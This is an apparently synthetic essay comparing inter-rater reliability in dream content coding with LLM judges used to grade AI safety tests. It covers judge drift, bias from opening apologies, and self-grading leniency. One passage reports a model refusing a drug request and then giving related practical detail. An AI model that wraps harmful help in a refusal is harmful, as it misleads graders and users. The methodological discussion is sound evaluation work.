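# Inter-rater reliability from dream content coding to LLM judges in AI safety evaluations

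## What do dream coding and LLM-judged safety tests have in common?

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which raters working independently give the same items the same scores. It matters whenever people use judgment to turn free text into numbers, because the results depend partly on who does the scoring. Dream researchers and AI safety evaluators share this problem. Dream researchers count characters, quarrels and emotions in written dream reports, while AI safety evaluators count the harmful answers that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, gives to a set of test prompts.

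Dream coding and LLM-judged safety tests are both forms of content analysis. The dream researcher Domhoff (2024), in *Measurement and Statistical Issues that Need to Be Addressed*, breaks the method into four steps: defining categories clearly enough that people can apply them reliably, counting how often each one occurs, turning the counts into percentages or ratios, and comparing the result with a control group or with norms. Dream content analysis goes back to Calvin Hall's studies in the 1940s, and *Dreamer-centered dream series method for enriched data* (2025) still describes it as the predominant approach in the field.

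A coding scheme is a set of written rules for assigning a category or score to a piece of text. AI evaluators usually call theirs a rubric. A coder is a human who applies the scheme, and an LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to apply it to another model's outputs. This section uses "rater" for both.

### From text to a comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether men's dreams are more violent than women's. Nobody can watch a dream, so the researcher has to work from written reports. The guide *Doing Research Projects on Dream Content* recommends asking a whole class to write down the last dream they remember, with its date, so that people don't pick their most frightening one. The researcher then throws out dreams more than six months old and reports shorter than about 50 words. Each group needs at least 100 to 125 reports, because smaller subsamples drawn from large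 collections too often failed to match the results for the full collection.

In *Dream content analysis*, Schredl (2010) has the researcher type out the reports and shuffle them before coding, so that the coder doesn't know which group a dream came from. The coder then applies a scheme to each report. In the most widely used one, which Hall and Robert Van de Castle published in 1966, an aggression is a deliberate act or feeling by which one character means to harm or annoy another. The scheme has eight classes of aggression, from unspoken hostility (A1) to killing (A8). The rules in *The Classification and Coding of Social Interactions* also settle many awkward cases. For example, a mother spanking her son counts as an aggression, an insult to someone's car counts as an insult to its owner, and squashing a bug is in the same class as hacking a woman to pieces.

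The researcher then counts and compares. In the Hall and Van de Castle norms, the table *Aggression* lists at least one aggression in 235 of 500 men's reports (47 percent) and 222 of 491 women's reports (45 percent). The kind of aggression differs more. Of the men's 402 aggressions, 201 were physical (50 percent), compared with 114 of the women's 337 (34 percent).

A safety test works similarly. An evaluator writes or collects prompts, many of which a model should refuse, and records the model's answers. The LLM judge receives each answer, usually with the prompt and the rubric, and outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The share of answers labelled unsafe is the judged harm rate. Some evaluators report its complement, the harmless response rate, and when the prompts are deliberate attacks, they report an attack success rate. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour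 in AI systems, the judge decides whether a response is an instance of a particular violation in the rubric, and six human annotators made the same decision about some of the same responses.

The finished comparison looks much the same whether a person or a model does the grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of the prompts, and the earlier Claude Opus 5 to 96.34 percent. These two figures correspond to the 50 and 34 percent in the dream norms.

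A dream coder searches a report for aggressions, of which there may be several or none, and then classifies each one. A safety judge, by contrast, usually gives one label to each answer. This difference affects which measures of agreement make sense.

### What reliability means, and what it leaves out

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account. The chatbot declines, but adds that most break-ins succeed because people reuse old passwords or pick security questions their friends could answer, and advises the user to check both on their own account. Under the rubric, an answer is unsafe if it gives meaningful help with the harmful request.

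One careful coder labels this response unsafe because the remark tells the user where to start. Another labels it safe because the model refused and the rest is ordinary security advice. They disagree because the rubric doesn't specify how much detail counts as meaningful help, not because either coder misread the response.

Such answers are common enough to affect published results. In the Anthropic test, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. In one scenario, it declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively and flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient rubric would probably have narrowed the gap without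 any change in either model.

Dream researchers have the same problem. Domhoff (1996), in *Finding Meaning in Dreams*, writes that gray areas remain at the edges of the categories even after painstaking trial and error. He also writes that a category without reliability between coders is useless, however psychologically important it might be, and that researchers have to discard it.

To find out whether coders agree, a researcher has two of them label the same items separately, then compares the results. They must work separately because agreement reached through discussion is no evidence that a third person would label the items the same way. Domhoff advises coders to discuss their differences and settle on one set of codings for the analysis, but only after both have finished.

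A rater can also agree or disagree with itself. Domhoff counts this as a second kind of reliability for dream coders, which a researcher checks by having the same person recode the reports at least three months later. With an LLM judge, the check takes minutes, because the researcher only has to run the judge again on the same answers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) did this with 11 older judge models on pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. Most models' judgments barely changed between runs, but three models changed between 3.1 and 5.7 percent of theirs, even though the researchers had used the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. Self-agreement is a weaker test than agreement with other raters, because a judge that labels the email answer safe every time agrees with itself perfectly but may still disagree with every human who reads it.

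Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named for. Schredl illustrates it with a made-up dream report in which the dreamer sees a monster and runs away as fast as possible. A scheme that counts only emotions the dreamer names gives this report an emotion score of zero. Two coders who follow the rules will agree on the zero, but both will miss the fear. The same can happen in the email case. If the evaluator added a rule that any mention of how break-ins happen makes an answer unsafe, the two coders would agree, but the test would count a lot of harmless security advice as harmful.

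### Why evaluators use a model as the judge

Safety evaluations use LLM judges mainly because there is too much material for human coders. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a separate part of the same system card, averages its scores over about 4,100 investigations for each model, most of which contain many conversations. If a human coder needed ten minutes per investigation, a low estimate given their length, one pass over one model would take about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks. Developers also want to test several versions of a model during training. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant call human evaluation costly and too slow for development, and single out safety as a domain that depends heavily on LLM judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit that compared safety judges with human labels on 6,442 samples, describes manual evaluation as prohibitively expensive at the scale of current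 attack testing.

Dream researchers also find hand coding laborious, but they have mostly continued to do it. Domhoff accepts that software can pick out emotions and a few frequent elements, such as objects, by searching for words, but he argues that most Hall and Van de Castle categories are too complicated for this method. His objection to word searches doesn't settle whether an LLM could apply those categories.

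Developers use safety evaluations to tell the public how a new model compares with the last one. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. Evaluation scores also guide decisions about safeguards. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate rose to 99.53 percent with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product in place. After seeing a similar effect in its child safety tests, Anthropic urged outside developers to add such safeguards to their own system prompts. It also considers external testers' findings when deciding whether to launch a model. When two versions score less than two percentage points apart, a small grading error can reverse their order.

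### Where the comparison is weak

The safety evaluator's job is easier in some respects. A dream report is an incomplete record of an experience that nobody else can inspect, and researchers can't produce dreams on demand. A safety evaluator can read the model's complete answer, collect ten thousand more overnight, and ask a human for a second opinion on any of them.

Human coders, however, typically get much more preparation than LLM judges. A Hall and Van de Castle coder learns the system through hours of practice, and according to *Coding Rules for the Hall/Van de Castle System*, almost nobody can use many of its categories without going back to the rules. Learners can practise on *The Brush Salesman*, a series of ten dreams chosen for its unusually large number of coding problems, and are supposed to code each dream themselves before looking at Hall and Van de Castle's coding. An LLM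 judge typically starts without practice, using a rubric in its prompt. An evaluator can do part of what training does for a coder by studying the judge's disagreements with human coders and rewriting the prompt, but the procedure doesn't require this.

A dream coder works through a few hundred reports, while one LLM judge may score a whole benchmark for every model run on it. Errors that fall in both directions partly cancel in a count and matter less as the number of items grows, but a consistent slant does not cancel and matters just as much over many items.

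Human coders can have slants too, and the dream norms show how much one could change the results. Rejections and refusals (class A3) make up 122 of the women's 337 aggressions but only 71 of the men's 402. If a coder didn't regard a snub as aggression and left out the whole class, the share of aggressions that are physical would rise to 61 percent for men and 53 percent for women, and the gap between the sexes would drop from 16 points to 8. Blind coding wouldn't prevent this, because the coder would be leaving out something that one group's dreams contain more of. A second coder would help, because they would disagree with the first on nearly 200 items and so reveal the problem.

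The same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge. Suppose two models each give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, and the judge labels every answer that opens with a refusal as safe. If 40 of the first model's unsafe answers and 10 of the second's open that way, the measured harm rates will be 6 and 9 percent, even though the models are equally unsafe. Running the judge again would give the same rates, and using 10,000 prompts would only narrow the error margins around them.

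Something close to this happens in practice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added a stock apology to the start of one model's answers and changed nothing else. With five of their 11 judges, this raised the share of safety comparisons that the apologising model won by ten percentage points or more. With one judge, the share fell by eight points. Evaluators also can't assume that judges err in a particular direction. The standard judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* substantially overestimated how often attacks succeeded, so an attack could look stronger just by causing more false alarms. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which tested how the tense and language of a request affect a model's safety, the judge more often erred by missing harms that human experts had caught.

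A last difference is that an LLM judge may come from the same company as the model it grades, or have learned from much the same text. One possible result is self-enhancement bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Anthropic tested for something close to it by having Claude models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling them in one condition that Claude had written the transcript and in the other that a different company's model had. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, was slightly more lenient when told the author was Claude, by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. But the test isolates the effect of the author's name, so it could not detect a blind spot that judge and author share, which would lower the severity score equally in both conditions.

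Human coders also share blind spots, and sometimes only an outsider reveals them. In one study that Schredl reviews, two coders' ratings of dream realism correlated at only 0.38, compared with 0.75 and 0.67 in two similar studies. When the researchers discussed the discrepancy, they learned that one coder had grown up in Egypt and had a different sense of which events were realistic. Two coders from the same town might have agreed closely, and the researchers would not have learned that the ratings depended on where the coders came from.

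## Did early dream researchers check that their raters agreed?

Several early dream researchers checked whether their raters agreed, starting around 1950. Before that, the issue hardly arose. Julius Nelson in 1888 and Mary Whiton Calkins in 1893 published counts from introspective studies, in which people recorded their own dreams. When dreamers code their own dreams, there is no second rater's coding to compare with theirs.

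By the 1940s psychologists were scoring things the dreamer had not reported, such as a hidden conflict with a parent. Two people can fairly easily check each other's count of the dogs in a dream, but it is much harder to see how they would check whether a missed train stands for a fear of leaving home.

### Hall's jigsaw puzzle

Before Calvin Hall counted aggressions in dreams, he tried to work out a person's main inner conflict from a series of their dreams, in *Diagnosing Personality by the Analysis of Dreams* (Hall, 1947). He wanted to do this more scientifically than the psychoanalysts, who in his view built theories on selected examples and disliked controls and statistics. He had 71 students write down the previous night's dreams at the start of class on 23 days, and a second class of 75 kept dream notebooks. He also hid the dreamers' identities, because an interpreter who already knew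 that a student had religious doubts would be tempted to find them in the dreams. Hall called this error the fallacy of pseudo-validity.

The interpreter read the whole series and looked for a "spotlight dream", one whose meaning seemed obvious. That dream suggested a conflict, which the interpreter then looked for in the other dreams. If the conflict didn't fit them, the interpreter tried others until the dreams made a coherent whole. Hall compared the process to a jigsaw puzzle, where the test is whether the pieces fit.

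One of Hall's cases was a 20-year-old student who dreamed of going to Italy to teach and having great difficulty leaving home. Hall took this as the spotlight dream and concluded that she wanted independence but feared losing the security of her family. He then used this conclusion to interpret her other dreams. When she couldn't find the right train in a big station, he took it to mean that she was afraid to go. When she broke her leg and enjoyed the attention in hospital, it was because an injured daughter can't move out. When she took a trip out west with her family, it was a way to get away from home without leaving them.

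Then she dreamed that her mother died. Hall saw that this dream, taken alone, could express hostility toward her mother. It could also mean that the family would break up and force her to become independent or, as he added in a note, that she wanted her mother's place beside her father. He singled out the reading about independence as consistent with the unifying theme. The theme thus helped him choose a reading that then counted as support for the theme. An interpreter who began with the mother's death might have produced an equally coherent but rather different picture of the young woman. Coherence is no basis for choosing between the two pictures, and an interpreter working alone would never learn that there was a second one.

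Hall listed agreement between people as the first of five ways to validate an interpretation, and thought it best for people to interpret the dreams independently and then compare results. For several months, six people met weekly and worked through about thirty dream series. They usually received the dreams a week ahead so they could form their own views before the discussion. Hall reported a large degree of agreement, with no major differences, but said he could not yet express it in numbers.

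This was a weak check. Hall thanks five students from the seminar by name, so he was probably the sixth member, and students may hesitate to contradict their professor. All six also knew the basic Freudian principles. Hall recognized in his discussion of predictions that such shared expectations could mislead. His group had correctly predicted that a student couple would soon separate, but he pointed out that if 95 percent of college romances end, a blind guess would be right 95 percent of the time. Likewise, if six readers all expect young people to be torn between home and independence, they will often agree on that conflict whatever the dreams contain.

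Hall found less support in independent evidence. He asked 25 "expert" judges to match personality sketches based on dreams with sketches based on the Rorschach inkblot test, but they could not.

### Reis puts numbers on agreement

One of Hall's doctoral students, Reis, soon supplied the missing numbers. Between June 1949 and September 1950 he studied 12 male and 12 female college students, using ten dreams from each. He wanted to know whether the dreams alone gave the same picture of a personality as the dreams plus free associations, the thoughts that came to the dreamers as they talked about their dreams. His 1951 thesis used a 25-item scale drawn from psychoanalytic theory, and raters scored each item a, b or c.

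The items called for broad judgments about the whole person, because Reis thought clinicians worked that way. He believed raters could make such judgments reliably if they learned the technique in personal training sessions rather than from a scoring manual. Rating one student's dreams took four to five hours, or about twice that with the associations included.

Reis made three comparisons:

- Lane, a graduate student, rated 24 other dream series before the main study, and Reis compared her ratings with his own.
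- Johnson-Dyer, an undergraduate, did the same for ten of the 24 series in the main study, using both the dreams and the associations.
- Reis compared his own ratings of all 24 students before and after he had collected their associations.

Two identical ratings earned one point. Ratings one step apart, such as a and b, earned half a point, and a paired with c earned nothing. The resulting average is easy to misread, because raters who ignore the dreams also collect points. Suppose that two raters pick letters at random and use each one a third of the time. All nine combinations are then equally likely:

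| | Second rater: a | Second rater: b | Second rater: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: a | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First rater: b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First rater: c | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The nine cells add up to 5, so two raters picking at random would score 5/9 on average, or about 0.56. A score of 0.78 is only halfway between that and perfect agreement.

Some later researchers treated near misses more leniently than Reis. *Dream content analysis* notes that Gaillard and Phelippeau reported agreement of 88 to 98 percent in 1977 for scales they had cut to five categories, but they counted a difference of one point as full agreement. By that standard, two raters who picked among five categories at random, with equal probability, would agree 52 percent of the time.

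Reis compared his results with chance by reporting, for his items, how confidently one could reject the idea that the raters had agreed by luck. But he assumed that raters use a, b and c equally often, and he conceded that a critic might challenge this. If each rater instead independently picks b 80 percent of the time and a and c 10 percent each, they will match on 66 percent of items and be one step apart on another 32 percent, for an expected score of 0.82. An observed score of 0.80 would then be slightly worse than chance, though Reis's assumption would make it look far better.

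The most extreme case was the first item, on the Oedipus complex, where every rating was b and the raters agreed completely. If raters used each rating equally often, two of them would match on ten students in a row by chance only once in 59,049 tries, which makes the item look extremely reliable. But two raters who wrote b for everyone without reading any dreams would also have agreed completely. As Reis said, the item also could not distinguish one student from another.

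Reis still thought that the ratings were right. He wrote that the raters had not kept track of how often they used each letter and had chosen whichever fitted the case best. He believed that everyone in the sample had an unresolved Oedipus complex. That is possible, just as a thermometer can correctly show the same temperature for 24 healthy people, but a thermometer also shows a different temperature when someone has a fever. Reis needed dream series from people who, on other evidence, had no such complex, to find out whether his raters would ever choose a letter other than b. An AI evaluator has the same problem if a human coder and an LLM judge both label every answer in a test set as safe.

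Of the three comparisons, the one with Lane is the most convincing. Johnson-Dyer relied partly on associations that Reis had drawn out and written down himself. Reis wanted associations that fitted into an internally coherent picture of the personality, and he urged the students to integrate what they produced, so Hall's coherence test was already part of how he collected the evidence.

The comparison of Reis with himself is even weaker evidence, because he already had a view of each student when he began collecting the associations. Reis, unlike his co-workers, could skip an item when he saw too little evidence. He made 554 of 600 possible ratings from the dreams alone and 585 after the associations, so the extra material added few ratings. He concluded that raters could judge many of the 25 items reliably.

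### What is a death worth?

Other researchers wanted a single number for how much hostility or dependency a dream contained. They gave different events different weights and added them up. Leon Saul and Edith Sheppard worked on this through the 1950s, and the title that Saul and Sheppard (1956), in *An attempt to quantify emotional forces using manifest dreams*, chose describes the aim well. (The manifest dream is the dream as the dreamer reports it, without any hidden meaning.)

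Two years earlier, the pair and three colleagues had published a hostility scale that ran from 1 for a minor discomfort to 6 for a death. If researchers add up such scores, six minor discomforts count as much as one death. In a hostility scale that Sheppard published in 1964, a death scored 4, an injury 2 and a discomfort 1, so four discomforts would count as much as one death.

Sheppard also built an "ego scale" to measure how well a personality held together. Its eight categories used weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. For body image, a bizarre deformity scored 8, a mutilation or critical injury 4, a mild illness 2, and a dream with no mention of ill health 1. In *New Directions in the Study of Dream Content*, Domhoff (1999) objects that raters may have trouble telling a deformity from a mutilation, and that nobody has explained why a deformity should count twice as much.

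These two faults are worse together, because the weights magnify disagreements between categories that are hard to tell apart. Suppose two raters score twenty dreams for body image. They agree that nineteen contain only healthy people, but in the last dream one sees a deformity and the other a mutilation. They agree on 95 percent of the dreams, but their totals are 27 and 23, a difference of 17 percent.

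In 1961, Whitman and colleagues used an oddly weighted dependency scale to study the effects of drugs on dreams. A dreamer who sought help scored 1, while one who ate food scored 6. Hall's co-author Van de Castle later remarked that this made a ham sandwich six times as dependent as accepting a helping hand. Whitman's team concluded that imipramine, prochlorperazine and phenobarbital all increased dependency in dreams, but a drug that led people to dream about eating more often would also have raised the score. A reliability check would not have exposed this problem, because raters would have easily agreed on whether a dreamer ate food.

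Sheppard checked agreement between raters. *Thematic Analysis of Dreams* (Sheppard and Rosenhan, 1965) is a ten-page article on inter-scorer reliability, published eleven years after the first hostility scale and two years after Sheppard first published on the ego scale. There is less evidence about whether agreement was checked for the 1954 hostility scale or for Whitman's scale. Critics of the weights give no agreement figures for either, but they object that the numbers are arbitrary, which doesn't establish that only one person did the scoring.

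### Agreement figures from 1959 to 1966

The best evidence that early researchers reported reliability comes from a New Zealand dissertation, Gillespie's *Anxiety and the Content of Dreams* (1970). It reviews studies that linked dreams to personality and gives agreement figures for work by Beck and Hurvich, Beck and Ward, Rychlak, Goldhirsh, and Framo and colleagues, all published within four years. Most of these researchers asked raters whether a dream contained a certain kind of element, but Rychlak had them choose the dream's main theme.

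| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and Hurvich, 1959 | Any "masochistic" element | 229 of 240 dreams (95 percent) |
| Rychlak, 1960 | Affiliation, reward or tension as the theme | About 94 percent of 32 dreams |
| Beck and Ward, 1961 | Any "masochistic" element | 96 percent of 216 dreams |
| Goldhirsh, 1961 | Any sexual element | 158 of 160 dreams (99 percent) |
| Goldhirsh, 1961 | Any sex crime | 156 of 160 dreams (98 percent) |
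| Framo and colleagues, 1962 | Any threat | 169 of 189 dreams (89 percent) |

Framo's figure is more impressive than it looks beside the others, because it required three raters to agree and not two.

None of these studies tested symbolism directly, but McReynolds, Landes and Acker came closer in 1966. Two raters scored the dreams of 30 male college students for sexual and hostile content, using symbolic cues as well as what the reports plainly described. Gillespie gives their inter-rater reliability as 85 percent for sexual content and about 90 percent for hostility. Two other raters, who used only manifest cues to score ten areas such as money, school and family, reached 95 percent on the combined score. The symbolic cues may not explain the difference, because the topics, raters and type of score also differed.

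A high agreement rate on a yes-or-no question can also be misleading if few of the answers are yes. Goldhirsh's two scorers disagreed about sex crimes in four of 160 dreams, which is 97.5 percent agreement. Four disagreements would be very few if at least one scorer had found a crime in 50 dreams, but if at least one had found a crime in only six, the scorers would have disagreed about four of those six.

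Beck and Hurvich's rule was lenient in another respect. A dream counted as masochistic if it contained at least one masochistic element, so two raters could agree about a dream even if one pointed to a rejection and the other to a failed exam. Such agreement may be good enough for comparing depressed patients with other people, but it is poor evidence that the raters saw the same thing.

Gillespie mentions no agreement check for some older studies in his survey, including work by Gordon in 1953 and Bolgar in 1954, who scored dreams with methods borrowed from other personality tests, and a 1955 study of authoritarian attitudes by Meer. This is weak evidence that researchers only began to report agreement around 1959, because Gillespie gives Gordon and Bolgar a sentence each, which leaves little room for such details, and the comparisons that Reis made are older than all three studies.

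Hall took a shortcut in a 1966 study of psychiatric patients by scoring the dreams himself, rechecking his own scoring, and relying on the agreement that he and Van de Castle had already found for the same categories. Dream researchers still consider this acceptable, and *Dream content analysis* advises that users of a well-established scale can cite earlier reliability figures instead of computing new ones. The advice is sound only if new raters apply the scale as the first ones did.

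### The scale that new judges could not use

In a 1964 study of how two films shown just before bedtime affected people's dreams, David Foulkes and Allan Rechtschaffen found that this can fail. They rated each report for imagination from 1 to 7, based on how elaborate the dream was, whether it broke the laws of nature, and how unusual its topic was. Quite different dreams could get the same rating. A 4 was right for a fairly elaborate story in which nothing impossible happened, but also for a dream that had hardly any story but in which someone's identity kept changing. The rater had to decide how far impossible events made up for a lack of plot.

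Two extensively trained judges agreed reasonably well. Their scores correlated at 0.78 for dreams from rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and at 0.86 for reports from non-REM sleep. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly. But these correlations used each subject's average score, which can hide disagreement about single dreams. If one judge scores a subject's two dreams 2 and 6, and the other scores them 6 and 2, both averages are 4.

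Foulkes then moved to another university and tried to teach the scale to new judges. In a statement that Domhoff quotes, he reported that the scale was hard to communicate and that good reliability was hard to achieve. The dreams his team had picked as standards for the ratings now seemed to him "somewhat idiosyncratic to the judges who selected them". He added that even the original agreement was not entirely satisfactory, given how much training the first judges had received.

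If Foulkes had not moved, the scale would probably be known for two decent correlations. The original figures couldn't have revealed the problem, because both judges had learned the scale in the same group. Agreement within a team depends on both the written rules and the unwritten understanding its members share. The same doubt applies to Reis, who preferred personal training to a manual, and to Hall's seminar.

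Like the new judges at Foulkes's second university, an LLM judge receives the written rubric but not the conversations in which the coders worked out what the rubric meant. Two people who wrote a rubric together may agree on nearly everything, and a model that reads the same rubric may still apply it differently. The coders' agreement with each other therefore can't replace a comparison between the judge and the coders.

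Domhoff regards vague categories as the biggest weakness of most rival coding systems, and says that researchers outside the original team often struggle to match its reliability. He advocates the Hall and Van de Castle system and details only one case, the imagination scale, so it is hard to check how often this happens. Domhoff (2024) still considers rating scales useful for qualities that also come in degrees in waking life, such as emotional intensity, and for those with no specific content, such as vividness.

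For many scales, nobody outside the original team checked whether raters agreed. Domhoff writes that most scales appeared in only one or two investigations. When Peter Hauri compared a large number of them on the same 100 dreams in 1975, each scale's creators or their close associates did the scoring. His study could show how the scales related to one another, but not whether outsiders could use them.

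### How common was it?

Carolyn Winget and Milton Kramer's 1979 book *Dimensions of Dreams* collects 132 dream scales and rating systems published in English, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many came with reliability figures. The scales described above are enough to refute the general claim that early researchers scored symbolism and personality without reporting reliability, since Reis reported it for psychoanalytic judgments and McReynolds and colleagues reported it for symbolic cues. They don't show whether most early researchers did the same.

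The figures that exist are also hard to compare because the studies calculated agreement differently. Reis gave half credit for near misses, Goldhirsh counted every dream in which neither scorer saw a crime as an agreement, and Foulkes and Rechtschaffen correlated averages. The method can affect the result more than the raters do. Domhoff reports that Hall and Van de Castle compared different ways of calculating reliability and found that the results could range from zero to 100 percent.

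## How did Hall and Van de Castle measure agreement, and how much did they find?

Calvin Hall and Robert Van de Castle measured agreement by taking every coding that at least one of them had made and calculating the percentage that both had made identically. In their 1966 reliability study, they agreed on 54 percent of aggressions, 76 percent of characters, and 96 percent of negative words such as "not". They got these figures after merging several categories that they couldn't code consistently.

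### Categories that two people can apply

Hall first drafted the system in the 1940s, and Domhoff writes that he and Van de Castle spent two strenuous years revising it in the 1960s. They read large numbers of dream reports and grouped what they found into discrete categories. A coder who uses these categories decides whether a particular event belongs in one, and never has to decide how hostile or imaginative a whole dream is. The eight classes of aggression, with examples adapted from *The Classification and Coding of Social Interactions*, are typical:

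| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hostility that a character feels but doesn't express | The dreamer gets angrier and angrier but keeps quiet |
| A2 | Criticism, yelling, scowling | A father calls the dreamer a bad driver |
| A3 | Rejection, refusal, demands, deceit | A boyfriend writes to announce that he won't write again |
| A4 | A serious accusation or a verbal threat of harm | An employee threatens to punch his boss |
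| A5 | Theft or destruction of possessions | A man sets fire to a farmer's barn |
| A6 | Chasing, capturing, confining, physical coercion | A gorilla is catching up with the dreamer |
| A7 | An attempt at physical harm, or a threat with a weapon | Two boys throw stones at each other |
| A8 | Killing | A husband takes a gun from a drawer and shoots his wife |

The numbers in A1 to A8 are only labels, so a killing and a silent grudge each add one to the total. Researchers can add up A1 to A4 as nonphysical aggression and A5 to A8 as physical aggression, or compare a single class with the norms. Domhoff argues that this avoids any assumption about how much worse one aggression is than another. That is true of the separate counts but less true of the overall total, which weights every aggression equally. A reader who dislikes the total can still go back to the eight counts, which is impossible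 with a single hostility score.

Hall and Van de Castle gave up detail where they couldn't agree. They began with a long list of settings but couldn't reach adequate agreement, so they kept little more than indoor and outdoor, plus a judgment of how familiar the place was to the dreamer. They got good agreement on emotions only by limiting themselves to anger, apprehension, sadness, confusion and happiness, and by ignoring how strong the emotion was, so they coded mild unease and terror alike.

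### Deciding what counts as one item

Two coders can understand a category the same way and still disagree about how many examples of it a dream contains. Many of the rules in the *Coding Rules for the Hall/Van de Castle System* exist to prevent this. For example, a brother counts as a character even if the dreamer only walks into his room, but the people in "I wonder if people believe in ghosts anymore" and the unseen driver of a car that hits the dreamer's don't count.

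An aggression has to be deliberate, so the coder records an accidental injury as a misfortune. Other rules determine how many aggressions to record when hostility continues, since one coder could otherwise count a fight once while another counted every punch. When a big sailor pushes a smaller one, hits him and kicks him, the coder records one aggression, because all three acts belong to the same class and nothing interrupts them. When a stranger calls a man yellow, threatens to set his gang on him and comes at him with a knife, the coder records three, one each in classes A2, A4 and A7. A woman who rips up some of her husband's old love letters, goes downstairs to sew and watch television, and then returns to rip up the rest commits two aggressions, because she stopped in between.

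Rules can't cover everything, so learners also study Hall and Van de Castle's own coding decisions. Domhoff suggests learning the system with a partner and trying it on 25 or 30 dream reports before turning to the Brush Salesman practice dreams. *Examples of Coded Dreams* adds twenty dreams from girls aged 12 and 13. The introduction to *The Brush Salesman* also recommends coding a whole series for one category before starting the next. The coder then has fewer rules to remember at once and is more likely to apply them consistently.

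The dream in *Brush Salesman #3* shows how fine the coding decisions can be. The dreamer is with some other boys, who stop to go swimming. He throws down the helmet of his wet suit, calls out "five dollars", and a boy pays to rent it. Lending someone a possession normally counts as friendliness, but Hall and Van de Castle didn't count this because the dreamer was acting for his own benefit and hadn't picked anyone in particular to help. They classed the helmet as clothing, but conceded that there was a strong argument for calling it recreational equipment. Since a learner could understand the dream correctly and still choose differently, the published coding gives later coders a precedent to follow.

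### Perfect agreement

To compare two coders, Hall and Van de Castle used a measure they called perfect agreement:

perfect agreement = agreements ÷ (agreements + disagreements)

Domhoff gives an example in which one coder records 47 killings and the other records 48, with 45 in common. That leaves two that only the first coder recorded and three that only the second did, so perfect agreement is 45 ÷ (45 + 2 + 3), or 90 percent. In general, if the coders make *a* and *b* codings and share *s* of them, perfect agreement is *s* ÷ (*a* + *b* − *s*).

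The calculation leaves out everything that neither coder marked. This is hard to avoid, since a dream report has no definite number of places where a killing might have happened but didn't. It also makes high scores harder to reach. If the same coders had marked each of 1,000 sentences "killing" or "no killing", with at most one killing per sentence, they would have disagreed about five and agreed about 995, for a score of 99.5 percent.

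The perfect agreement measure doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. Domhoff thinks it doesn't need to, because dream coders pick events out of a text and aren't forced to choose between two labels. Other researchers prefer a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.

### The 1966 results

Hall and Van de Castle each coded the same 50 or 100 dream reports for every category. These are most of the results, as Domhoff reproduces them:

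| Category | Dreams | Codings by coder A | Codings by coder B | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, all details | 100 | 276 | 276 | 76% |
| Settings | 100 | 139 | 142 | 73% |
| Emotions | 100 | 78 | 70 | 63% |
| Aggressions | 50 | 45 | 46 | 54% |
| Friendly interactions | 50 | 38 | 38 | 61% |
| Sexual interactions | 50 | 12 | 12 | 64% |
| Misfortunes | 50 | 23 | 18 | 71% |
| Good fortunes | 50 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
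| Successes | 50 | 6 | 8 | 56% |
| Failures | 50 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Activities | 50 | 245 | 251 | 85% |
| Objects | 50 | 298 | 300 | 83% |
| Negative words | 50 | 91 | 87 | 96% |

The perfect score for failures is the least informative number in the table because it rests on only four codings. If each coder had found four failures but only three had matched, agreement would have been three out of five, or 60 percent. The aggression figure rests on over ten times as many codings, and it still has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction.

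The figure for settings looks low, perhaps because the coders had to do more than choose between indoors and outdoors. Combining place with familiarity gives 16 possible codings, and the coders also had to decide where one setting ended and the next began. In the swimming dream, Hall and Van de Castle had to decide whether the truck was a separate setting (they decided it was) and how familiar the gorge was, since it looked much like a place the dreamer remembered from summer camp.

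The disagreement over emotions is more surprising, because coders had only five to choose from and the dreamer normally had to state the emotion outright. Coders could, however, infer an emotion from a bodily reaction, such as sadness from tears at news of a death. That left some room for judgment, but it's hard to tell whether it explains much of the disagreement.

The study also reports agreement on each detail of a character. The coders agreed 93 percent of the time that a character was present, 92 percent on whether it was an individual or a group, 89 percent on gender, 81 percent on identity and 92 percent on age. They agreed on all of these 76 percent of the time. If all of these percentages have the same denominator, identity accounts for 12 of the 17 points between agreeing that a character was present and agreeing on everything. This makes sense because identity includes how well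 the dreamer knows the character, which dreamers often don't mention. A researcher who only wants to compare the numbers of men and women in dreams can therefore rely on the codings more than the 76 percent suggests.

### Equal totals can hide different codings

The two coders shared about 32 codings of aggression, although their totals of 45 and 46 would suggest almost complete agreement. The estimate of 32 comes from the formula for perfect agreement. The coders made 91 codings together, so if *s* is the number they shared, *s* ÷ (91 − *s*) must be about 0.54. The whole number that fits is 32, since 32 out of 59 is 54 percent. That leaves 13 of coder A's codings and 14 of coder B's without a match.

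This calculation counts an event that both coders noticed but coded differently as two disagreements, one for each coder. Hall and Van de Castle may have counted such an event only once. Their figures for sexual interactions suggest that they did. Each coder made 12 codings, and the published agreement was 64 percent, which matches nine out of 14. The stricter method would give 60 percent for nine shared codings and 71 percent for ten. If they counted aggressions the same way, the result was probably about 27 out of 50. Under either method, a large share of each coder's aggressions had no exact match in the other's list.

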